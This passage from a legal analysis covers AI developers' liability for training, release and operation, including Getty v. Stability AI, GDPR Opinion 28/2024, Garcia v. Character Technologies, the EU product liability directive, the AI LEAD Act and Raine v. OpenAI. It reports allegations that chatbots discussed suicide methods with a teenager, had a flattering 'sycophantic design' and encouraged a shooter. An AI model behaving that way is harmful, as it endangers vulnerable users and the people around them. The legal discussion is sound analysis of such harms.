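Copyright is national, so the place of training can defeat a claim that would otherwise succeed. In *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, heard in London, Getty originally claimed that Stability AI had infringed its copyright by copying its photographs for training. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, Getty accepted by the end of the trial that it had no evidence that the model had been trained in the UK, and it dropped that claim. It also abandoned its copyright claims over the model's outputs. Its remaining copyright claim depended on whether the model was itself an infringing copy.

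The English judgment does not settle whether training in the UK would be lawful. Montagnon notes in *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* that the judge had the order state that Getty withdrew this part of its case and that the court did not rule on it. Getty is pursuing the training claim in the United States, where it says Stability AI trained the model. It first sued in Delaware and has since refiled in California, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve.

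A developer might respond by training in a country with permissive rules and selling access elsewhere. Japan, for example, allows copying for data analysis if the purpose is not to enjoy the work itself, unless the copying would unreasonably harm the owner. If the weights contain no copy of the work, owners in the countries where customers use the model could challenge only its outputs. If the weights do contain a copy, bringing them into another country creates a new claim there. English law on importing and dealing in infringing copies is meant for such cases, since it targets dealings further down the supply chain, as Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* explains.

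The European Union has tried to close this gap with its AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A recital, which explains the Act but does not itself impose duties, states that this requirement applies wherever the training took place. Copyright owners can also base claims on the model's use in Europe. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested, in an opinion that does not bind the judges, that Google could be liable for Gemini answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

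### Personal data and Opinion 28/2024

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), nearly any operation on information about an identifiable person needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. Scraping a web page that names someone, storing it and training on it are all such operations. A developer that does any of these without a legal basis breaks the law at that point, even if the finished model never mentions the person.

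Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises many American technology companies, asked what such a breach means for a model already in use. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, answered in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Its answer depends on whether the model still holds personal data. The Board refused to assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain the data by questioning it, deliberately or by accident. Earlier in 2024, the Hamburg authority had taken the more lenient view that large language models do not store personal data at all.

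If a company trains a model unlawfully and then operates it while it still contains personal data, the authority has to consider whether training and operation serve separate purposes, and how far the unlawful training undermines the legal basis for operation. The Board did not adopt a general rule that unlawful training makes every later use unlawful, but it also did not accept that releasing the model makes the unlawful training irrelevant.

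If a company deploys another developer's model and the model still contains personal data, the company has its own duty to make an appropriate check that the developer did not build it by processing data unlawfully. For instance, it could look at whether an authority or court has already found a breach. The Board expects a more detailed check where the risks are greater.

If the developer makes the model truly anonymous before anyone deploys it, the GDPR no longer applies to the model, so the unlawful training should not affect its later operation. The GDPR would still apply to new personal data, such as what users type into a chatbot, and the developer remains responsible for the original breach.

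The Board's approach resembles the copyright argument about weights but is stricter for developers. A copyright owner normally has to prove copying, whereas a developer that claims its model is anonymous must support the claim with documents and test results. An authority may fine the company and order it to delete the unlawfully processed part of the dataset or, if that is not possible, the whole dataset or the model. The Opinion guides the authorities but does not bind courts, so a judge could disagree with the Board about what a set of weights contains.

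### Claims that must wait for harm

A data protection authority can act on unlawful training before anyone suffers damage, but individuals cannot claim compensation under the GDPR until they have suffered some. In *UI v. Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's highest court held that a breach alone is not enough, though the damage need not be serious.

American judges have disagreed about whether a training-stage violation harms a publisher enough for a federal lawsuit. A US statute forbids removing copyright information, such as an author's name, from a work in some circumstances, and developers often remove it when they extract text for training. In November 2024 a New York federal judge dismissed such a claim by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet because they had not shown a concrete injury. Five months later Judge Stein, in the same court, held that the Times and the other publishers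 had shown enough injury to bring theirs, but he dismissed the Times's own claim against OpenAI for other reasons.

Negligence law leaves much less room for claims over training alone. Suppose a developer carelessly trains a medical chatbot on a fraudulent drug study that recommends a dangerous dose, and copies the study without permission. The study's publisher can sue over the copying at once, subject to fair use. Patients have no claim for injury until they take the dose and are hurt, even if training was the developer's only careless act. If the developer discovers the fraud and retrains the model before anyone follows the advice, the publisher still has a claim, but no patient does.

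## Release as the act: product liability

A patient harmed because a chatbot misled her about a drug dose can try to sue over the chatbot as a defective product, rather than base her case on its training data. Product liability law in the United States treats the sale or distribution of the product as the wrongful act. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), a business that sells or distributes a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes. Under Section 2, whether a product is defective depends on its condition "at the time of sale or distribution". The court therefore asks whether the chatbot was defective when the seller supplied it, even though the patient was harmed later.

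Catherine Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's blueprint, such as a hairline crack that makes a Coca-Cola bottle explode. The maker is liable for this kind of defect no matter how careful it was. A design defect is a danger in the blueprint itself. The third kind is a failure to warn users of a risk they would not notice themselves.

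Every copy of a model's weights is identical, so an injured user will rarely have a defective copy to blame. Most AI claims will concern design or warnings, where the tests are closer to negligence. The 1998 Restatement requires the injured person to point to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. Few courts have adopted that test in full, according to Sharkey, but most weigh a design's risks against its benefits in some way. Under California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, the defendant must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, and jurors consider whether a safer design was feasible "at the time of manufacture".

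### What a release date fixes

The developer in the earlier hypothetical case released its model in September 2024 and updated it in June 2025. Suppose that in January 2025 researchers first published a fine-tuning method that would have prevented the harmful advice. If the court judges the design as of the original release, the method did not yet exist, and the user must identify a different alternative design. If the update counts as a new product, the method was already five months old, and the jury can ask why the developer didn't use it.

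The fixed date protects a seller from being judged in hindsight. It makes sense for a ladder, because the maker loses control of it when a shop sells it, although American law sometimes also requires a seller to warn of dangers it learns about later. The maker of a hosted model, however, still controls it after release and could have changed it on any day before the injury.

A statute of repose can run from the same date. Developers usually retire hosted models in much less than ten years, so a ten-year cut-off matters most for copies that stay in use elsewhere. Suppose a developer licenses a model's weights in 2025 to a manufacturer, which builds them into a hospital device that it sells in 2030. A patient is injured in 2036, in a state where the ten years run from each defendant's own sale. She can still sue the device maker, but her claim against the developer ended in 2035, before she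 was hurt.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Product liability applies only if a model is a product. The third Restatement defines products as tangible goods and other items that people distribute and use in a similar way. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, and they rejected product claims over violent video games and Dungeons & Dragons books on that ground.

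In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida had to decide how those precedents apply to a chatbot. Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, died by suicide in 2024 after using it, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims.

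Garcia complained about what the characters had told her son, Sewell, but also that the app did not check users' ages, gave users no way to exclude indecent content and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Judge Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the conversations may have hurt Sewell, but that they were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

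That reasoning works well when a developer leaves out an age check, which is a feature engineers add around a model. It helps less when a single wrong answer injures someone. If a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose, the developer will argue that the fault lies in the information, and the patient will have to trace the answer to a design choice, such as the lack of a filter for questions about drugs.

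In her negligence ruling, the judge also held that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app to the public had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. She let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker because the complaint alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

In this ruling the court assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, and she never had to prove them. In July 2025 the court refused to allow an immediate appeal, the National Law Review reports. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle. The court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies had also agreed in principle to settle several similar suits,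 Nolan reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). No appeal court reviewed the ruling. Character.AI has since declared bankruptcy, Dupré reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

Courts disagree about whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeals court that treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product in 2025, and a federal judge in California who reached a similar result for some features of social media platforms. A California state judge held in 2023 that such platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims over them to proceed.

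California's state courts now face the same question about chatbots. In February 2026 the San Francisco court ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI be coordinated, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The order's heading, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing and gave it a "sycophantic design", meaning a tendency to flatter and agree with users.

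Google has taken the opposite position in a separate suit, brought by a father who blames its chatbot for his son's suicide. It argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's dynamic outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). The argument is strongest when the complaint concerns one unusual answer. It is weaker for a tendency to flatter users, because fine-tuning puts that tendency into the weights before release, so it is already present at the time of sale.

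### Harm without a sale

Even if every court agreed with Judge Conway, product liability would cover only harm from selling or distributing a product. Ramakrishnan describes several kinds of carelessness that this leaves out. An employee might steal the weights of a badly guarded model and use them to kill people. A foreign adversary might intercept weights that the developer was sending to a government agency for classified testing. Or the developer might judge a model too dangerous to release but give a copy to an outside tester, without discovering that someone in the tester's organisation is a threat. Nobody has sold or distributed a product in these cases, but the victims could still sue for negligence.

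Product liability also leaves a gap when a developer uses a model only internally. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that uses an unreleased model on message boards to sell its other chatbots. The model encourages one person's psychotic delusions about his brother, and he attacks him. The injured brother has no product liability claim because the developer never sold or distributed the model.

Whether product liability covers the release of an open-weight model may depend on the developer's motive. Publishing weights to gain a commercial advantage, for instance by making a rival's paid service less valuable, is arguably commercial distribution, but publishing them with no such aim almost certainly isn't. Courts could extend the law to non-commercial releases, as some have already extended it to leases. Ramakrishnan objects that product liability reaches everyone in the chain of distribution,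 so a hobbyist who downloaded the model and put it in a free app could also be liable for its defects.

Ramakrishnan also objects that product liability directs jurors to the finished design when the fault may lie in what the developer's staff did. Pre-training produces a model's weights, so nobody designs them in the ordinary sense. If a developer missed a dangerous tendency because it tested too little, asking jurors about "an alternative design" is a roundabout way of asking how much testing was reasonable. Users may also be hurt because employees failed to notice that a customer was misusing a sound model. Victims can often claim negligence in the same suit, but judges try to keep the verdicts consistent. In a case over a General Motors car, a California appeals court held that if the design was not defective, the company could not have designed it negligently.

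Product law also developed to protect buyers, and its tests can miss the danger to everyone else. After a criminal turned fertiliser into a weapon, a federal appeals court rejected the victims' claim against the manufacturer because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Similarly, an open-weight model might meet a biologist's expectations even though it could help someone start a pandemic.

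Timing is also difficult for a hosted model, whose release Ramakrishnan describes as a continuous process in which the developer keeps providing access, monitoring use and updating the model. A plaintiff could therefore argue that the developer distributes the model again in every session, so the court should judge the design as it stood on the day of the injury. Ramakrishnan does not make this argument and concludes instead that negligence fits the continuing work better. The Restatement's wording leaves room for the plaintiff's argument, but a court that accepted it would remove most of the benefit that sellers get from a fixed date.

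### The case for product liability

Sharkey sees the focus on the product as an advantage because developers' practices are often opaque. A victim can point to what the model did and to a safer way of building it, without reconstructing years of the developer's decisions. Twentieth-century judges made manufacturers strictly liable for faulty bottles for similar reasons, since customers could not see inside the factory.

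She also argues that product liability suits help uncover risks. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews a drug before it goes on sale, but new risks appear once a far more varied group of patients takes it. Lawsuits give the manufacturer a reason to keep testing, and what it learns goes back to the regulator. AI has no equivalent review before sale, so in her view product liability could fill the gap while governments work out their rules. She would treat AI as a product, whatever its physical form, because it can cause harm on a massive scale.

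Under Sharkey's framework, a developer can be responsible for dangers that others add after the sale. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the maker of a turbine sold without asbestos could be liable for failing to warn workers about asbestos parts that another company added later. Sharkey compares that maker to the developer of an image generator who learns that users are fine-tuning it on child sexual abuse material. The developer might have to warn people or build safeguards.

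Sharkey and Ramakrishnan agree that evidence about training and testing can support a product claim, but Ramakrishnan expects jurors to misjudge its importance when the question is about design. Sharkey's approach seems more useful to people injured by a released model, since they know what the model did but little about who was careless. It does not help victims of a stolen or internal model, because she holds that liability begins only after a product reaches the marketplace and hurts someone.

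### Europe's moving date

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will soon replace a 1985 law under which courts judged whether a product was defective as of the time its maker put it into circulation. The new directive keeps the product liability claim but changes that date. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect that the claimant has shown to be likely.

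The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, which settles a question that divides American courts. According to its recitals, this includes AI systems that customers reach over the internet. Information is not a product, however, so the developer of the medical chatbot could still argue that a wrong dose is merely bad information. A claimant could reply that the recitals hold a manufacturer responsible if it designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm.

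The Directive compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological damage and damage to property or data that they do not use for work. It doesn't cover damage to reputation, discrimination or invasion of privacy as such, so most of the libel, hiring and fingerprint claims discussed earlier fall outside it.

Under Article 7, a court takes into account when the product came onto the market or, if the manufacturer kept control afterwards, when that control ended. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply software updates, directly or through someone else. The developer of a hosted model can do that until it shuts the model down. If the model injures someone in its third year of service, a court would probably judge the model as it stood at the time of the injury, because the developer still had control. Control is less clear for downloaded weights, because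 the developer can offer a corrected file but cannot make anyone install it. A court would have to decide whether the offer alone is enough.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product came onto the market. Under Article 11 of the Directive, it loses that defence if the product is within its control and the defect comes from software, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Suppose a chatbot's safeguards against encouraging self-harm work well at launch in 2027. In 2028 people discover a phrasing that defeats them, and the developer does nothing. The developer cannot escape liability by showing that the chatbot was probably not defective at launch, although the injured person must still show that the public was entitled to expect a safer chatbot.

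Developers keep two protections. A better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so a company can release a repair without conceding the claim. A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The law refers to knowledge when the product came onto the market "or during the period" of the manufacturer's control. The reading that best fits the rest of the law would require a developer that hosts its system to prove that the defect was undiscoverable throughout that period, though no court has yet had the chance to decide this.

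Some of the gaps that Ramakrishnan finds in American law are smaller in Europe. The Directive covers a company that develops a product for its own use and first uses it commercially in the EU. The sales agent that never went on the market could therefore be a product if the developer ran it in the EU, and the injured brother could claim. The other gaps remain. A company that proves it never put a model on the market or into service is not liable, which protects a developer if someone steals its unreleased weights. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a business builds that software into a product, the business is liable and the original developer is not.

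### Deadlines and what restarts them

The injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of the company responsible. Regardless of when they find out, the right to sue ends ten years after the product came onto the market, or 25 years if the injury was so slow to appear that they could not have sued within ten.

For hosted models, the date for judging the product keeps moving while the developer can update it, but the ten-year period for claims runs from the first day on the market. An ordinary update does not restart that period. A *substantial modification* does, because the law then treats the result as a new product. EU or national safety rules may define which changes count. If they do not, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment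 did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. An AI system that keeps learning can substantially modify itself, and the ten years then run from when the modification is actually made.

Retraining a homework helper to give medical advice would probably be a substantial modification. Replacing a chatbot's weights with better ones might not be, if the risk assessment had foreseen regular improvement and the risks had not grown. A claimant could still argue that the new weights are themselves software, and so a separate product with its own ten-year limit on claims. Anyone outside the manufacturer's control who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market becomes liable as its manufacturer. For AI, that could include a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model for a new and riskier purpose.

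The Directive applies only to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", while the old law was to cover products from before that date, so neither covered products launched on December 9. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May.

Member states have until December 9 to write the rules into national law. One private party normally cannot sue another under a directive itself, so people in a country that misses the deadline will have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. Countries may not make the protection stronger or weaker, except that they may, within limits, abolish the defence that science could not have discovered the defect. A developer could therefore win with that defence in one country and lose a case over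 the same model in another.

### The example timeline under both systems

In the hypothetical case, the release in September 2024 and the update in June 2025 both came before December 9, 2026. The 1985 law would therefore govern the user's claim in Europe, even though the user sues in August 2028 and even if the update was a substantial modification. According to the recitals, that law left uncertainty over what a product is, so the user might first have to persuade a court that the model counts as one. If the developer substantially modified the model in February 2027, people injured afterwards by the modified version could use the new rules. A minor patch would presumably leave the model under the old rules permanently.

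The two systems are easier to compare if every date in the example moves three years later. The developer releases the model in September 2027, updates it in June 2028 and still hosts it in October 2029, when the user is injured. The user first has reason to connect the injury with the model in January 2030. The table assumes an American state with a two-year limitation period that starts at the injury and a ten-year statute of repose that starts at the sale. The last row applies a bill now before the U.S. Congress.

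| Rule | Court judges the model as of | Time to sue ends | Absolute cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state law | September 2027, or June 2028 if the update is a new product | October 2031 | September 2037, or June 2038 if the update is a new product |
| EU Directive | Probably October 2029 | January 2033 | September 2037, or June 2038 if the update is a substantial modification |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | September 2027, or June 2028 if the update is a new distribution | January 2034 | None |

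If researchers published a safer fine-tuning method in early 2029, it would help the European user's claim but not the American's, unless the American court treated the hosted model as a continuous release. The statute of repose would bar neither claim here, but it would bar both if the injury came in 2039, unless a later modification had started a new period.

### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems, so judges would no longer need to decide whether a chatbot is a product. It would cover financial and reputational injury as well as physical harm, which makes it much broader than the European law.

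The bill keeps the American date for judging a product. A claimant who alleges a defective design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk "at the time of sale or distribution". A claim over a missing warning would depend on what the developer knew or should have foreseen when the system left its control. The bill does not define control, so a court could follow the European law, treat a hosted model as still under the developer's control, and judge its warnings by what the developer knew or should have foreseen after release.

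It answers part of Ramakrishnan's objection about process. The definition of "design" includes selecting the training data, training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning, as well as unexpected skills or behaviours that appear in the system. Under that definition, jurors could treat inadequate testing as a design failure. A design claim over a model used only internally would still be difficult because of the reference to sale or distribution.

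A person would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. The period would not run while the victim was under 18 or unable to make legal decisions because of mental illness or intellectual disability, so a child injured at 14 could sue until age 22. The bill contains no statute of repose. Because it creates a federal claim with its own deadline, a state's ten-year statute of repose would probably not apply to that claim, although it could still bar a claim under state law.

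The bill would also apply to any suit filed after it becomes law, even if the harm and the conduct came earlier. A developer could therefore face a federal claim over a model it released in 2024, whereas the European Directive leaves such models under the old rules. The bill has not moved since the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee on its introduction. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site, still listed it as "Introduced" at the end of August 2026. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

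## Conduct at the time of use: monitoring, warnings and updates

American product law usually judges a design as of the day the seller distributed it, but the developer of a hosted model keeps making decisions about it afterward. People injured by the model can sue over those decisions too, usually for negligence.

### What a developer does while a model runs

A hosted chatbot includes more than the model's weights. The developer may give it standing instructions on, for example, how to respond to someone in distress. Software may save facts about the user and add them to later conversations. Filters check messages and answers, often by estimating the probability that a message concerns self-harm or violence. If that probability is high, the developer can block the answer, display a crisis line, end the conversation, send it to an employee for review, suspend the account or alert someone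 outside the company. The developer also updates the model over time and eventually retires it.

Engineers set up most of these steps in advance but can change them at any time. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT that let parents limit how a teenager uses the chatbot and alert them if the system detects possible distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a similar feature that would let adults name a trusted person for the company to notify.

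Negligence law is stricter about harmful acts than about failures to help. A passer-by normally has no duty to rescue a drowning stranger, but a driver who fails to brake cannot rely on that rule, because braking is part of driving. A developer whose chatbot gives a user dangerous advice is more like the driver, because the developer is operating the system that causes the harm. The no-duty-to-rescue rule becomes important when a user reveals a plan to hurt someone else and the developer tells nobody.

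### The duty to warn after a sale

A seller may have to warn customers about a danger that it discovers only after the sale. Section 10 of the third Restatement makes a commercial seller liable for harm caused by a failure to warn after the sale, if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. Four conditions must all hold:

- The seller is aware, or with reasonable care would be aware, of a substantial risk that its product will injure people or damage property.
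- The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
- A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

State courts do not all recognise a duty to warn after release, and some recognise only a narrower one. Where the duty exists, a hosted model meets its conditions more easily than most products. Suppose the developer of a medical chatbot learns in March 2027 that its answers give patients with kidney disease the wrong dose of a drug. The developer has its customers' email addresses and can show a notice when they next log in. If it does neither, a patient who takes the wrong dose in May could sue over the failure to warn, even if nobody could have discovered the fault at release. If the developer had published the weights instead, it could only post a notice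 and hope that the people running copies read it.

The third condition is harder to meet when the person at risk is unable to act on a warning. A notice that chatbots make mistakes will probably do little for a suicidal teenager, but a message to his parents might help.

Section 10 does not require the seller to repair anything. Under section 11, a seller is liable for a failed recall only if a government order under a statute or regulation required the recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and then carried it out carelessly. Some states go further, including California, whose standard jury instructions allow a jury to find a manufacturer negligent if a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled or modified the product. Michigan's highest court, however, refused in 1995 to create a duty to repair or recall.

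A recall is expensive largely because the products are in other people's homes and factories. The developer of a hosted model keeps it on its own servers, so a new filter or instruction could correct the kidney dose for every user at once. A court could therefore treat the failure to correct it as careless operation, to which the limits on recall duties would not apply. This is an inference from the reasons behind the rules, not a holding. Withdrawing the whole model would be a greater burden, because users would lose a service they rely on and the replacement might have its own faults.

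### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26, 2025 (*Complaint*, 2025). Their law firm, Edelson PC, detailed the allegations further that October in the *First Amended Complaint*, which includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

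Some of the parents' allegations concern the rules OpenAI wrote for its models. Guidelines from July 2022 told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. On May 8, 2024, five days before releasing its GPT-4o model, OpenAI replaced them with a document called the Model Spec. Under the new rules, the chatbot was to encourage users to seek support and to offer crisis resources, but not to "change or quit the conversation". On February 12, 2025, OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and moved it to a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The parents argue that the company gave up a clear refusal rule to keep users talking.

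They allege that ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods with Adam in January, so the February change is hard to blame for everything. They would also have to show how OpenAI put the new rule into effect, because a published document affects a running model only once engineers retrain the model or change its instructions. They have a stronger argument against the May 2024 rules, which predate Adam's first conversations about suicide by months. OpenAI could reply that both versions forbade the chatbot to encourage self-harm, and that a flat refusal can leave a distressed person without help.

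The parents also allege that Altman moved the launch to May 13, 2024, a day before a Google event, that months of planned safety tests shrank to one week, and that he overruled staff who wanted more time. The kind of test may matter more than the time spent on it. In a report on its later GPT-5 model, OpenAI gave GPT-4o a score of 100 percent on requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5 percent when the tests ran over several turns of conversation. The parents infer that OpenAI originally relied almost entirely on single questions. If they are right, another month of the same tests would not have exposed the weakness. Their stronger argument is that a careful developer would have tested long conversations before releasing a chatbot designed for such conversations.

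Altman defended OpenAI's general approach to safety at a conference on the day Adam died. He said the company learned to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". That defence works only if the company acts on the feedback, so it makes OpenAI's conduct after the release more important.

The parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored Adam's messages throughout and flagged 377 of them for self-harm, 23 with more than 90 percent confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and ChatGPT's saved memory included his age. Yet the parents say OpenAI never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text. On the last night, Adam uploaded a photograph that the software scored at zero for self-harm. OpenAI could argue from that score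 that it did not know of the danger in those final hours, while the parents could argue that the filter was defective.

Even if no employee read any of the flagged messages, hundreds of warnings from the company's own software are strong evidence of negligence, which depends only on what the company should have known. Whether an employee read them would matter in a libel case brought by a public figure, because malice must exist in a person's mind.

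In an answer filed on November 25, 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). According to TechSpot, OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the service, because its terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

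The chatbot's referrals to help are OpenAI's best answer to the claim about monitoring, since they suggest that a safeguard was working. The parents respond that the chatbot mentioned help and then continued the conversation. The misuse defence looks weaker, because OpenAI had written detailed rules for conversations about suicide and can hardly argue that such conversations were unforeseeable. A jury might still assign Adam a share of the fault.

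OpenAI's public account of the case, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), does not discuss the rule changes or the testing. In it, OpenAI objects that the parents quoted selected parts of chats that need more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them secret.

### One death, four possible breaches

The table sorts the main allegations by date. The defences in the last row are OpenAI's own, and the others are inferences about what it could argue.

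| Alleged breach | Date | Question for a jury | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model not to end conversations about self-harm | May 8, 2024 | Would a careful developer have kept the refusal rule? | Refusing can also harm people in distress |
| Short and narrow testing | Before May 13, 2024 | Would better tests have found the weakness in time to fix it? | Testing long conversations was not yet standard practice |
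| Taking self-harm off the disallowed list | February 12, 2025 | Did the change make the answers more dangerous? | Harmful answers had already begun in January |
| Not acting on flagged messages | December 2024 to April 2025 | What would a careful operator have done after so many flags? | More than 100 referrals to help, misuse, and earlier suicidal thoughts |

California allows two years to sue for wrongful death. The parents sued less than 16 months after the earliest of these dates, so they were in time whichever date applies. The date matters more for what OpenAI knew and for causation. A missed test in May 2024 led to Adam's death only through many later events, including his own decisions. A failure to respond to flagged messages in his last weeks is much more directly connected to his death. This helps the parents because courts have traditionally been reluctant, with some exceptions,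 to hold anyone liable for another person's suicide.

Unlike the negligence claims, the product liability claims fit the later conduct badly. The parents allege that GPT-4o was defective when it left OpenAI's "exclusive control", which is standard wording for physical products. But a hosted model never leaves the developer's control, and the same complaint alleges that OpenAI made the service worse in February 2025. Their strict liability claim for failure to warn depends on what was known or knowable at the time of manufacture and distribution. If that time is May 2024, the 377 flagged messages came too late to count.

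If OpenAI wins its main legal argument, that ChatGPT is a service and therefore outside product liability, the whole case would rest on those negligence claims. But OpenAI introduced parental controls only after the Raines sued, and California law bars using later safety measures to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make improvements. The state's supreme court held in 1974 that this bar does not apply to strict liability. A jury could therefore consider the parental controls as evidence of a defective design, but not of negligence.

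The case has moved slowly. It is one of twelve suits the San Francisco court coordinated in February 2026, a step OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) paused all twelve until a judge was assigned to run them. By December 1, 2026, there were 33 coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question.

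The newest of those suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that Mathias began to express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March, and that the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. By then OpenAI had known about the Raines' allegations for seven months. Habib's father can rely on what the company learned from Adam's death if a court judges OpenAI's care at the time of use, but not if it looks only at the release of a model that predates the Raines' suit.

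### Threats to people outside the conversation

The Raines' son used the chatbot himself, but other plaintiffs never did, and their claims are closer to the passer-by's case. A woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. No ruling on that request has been reported.

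On February 10, 2026, a shooter killed and injured people in a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In April, the families of seven victims sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the company had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). Thirty more people who were present, including students, teachers and a principal, sued in September. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that they accuse executives of protecting the company's public image at the expense of public safety. If the account was flagged before the attack, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have known of the danger, but it can still argue that it had no duty to report what it knew.

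American law generally imposes no duty to protect people from someone else's crime unless the defendant has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient is a serious danger to another person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Later California decisions have generally limited the duty to victims the therapist could identify.

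Unlike a therapist, a chatbot company doesn't diagnose its users, and it has hundreds of millions of them. But it scans their messages with software designed to detect danger, and some users tell a chatbot things they would otherwise tell only a therapist. A court could accept the comparison for a threat against a named school and reject it for vague talk about guns. The court would also have to decide whether Canadian or American law governs claims by people hurt in Canada.

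The plaintiffs can also argue that the developer created the danger, which does not require a special relationship. The judge in the Garcia case reasoned this way when she found that releasing Character.AI had created a foreseeable risk. The argument fits the Florida woman's allegation that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter, but it is much weaker if the chatbot only received his plans and the company warned no one.

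A developer can also take on a duty by offering protection. Under a long-standing rule, someone who undertakes a service to protect another person must use reasonable care if that person relies on the service or if carelessness makes the danger worse. Parents who turn on OpenAI's safety alerts may watch their child less closely. If an alert that should have been sent never arrives, they have a stronger claim than the Raines, who had no alerts to rely on.

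### The malfunction rule

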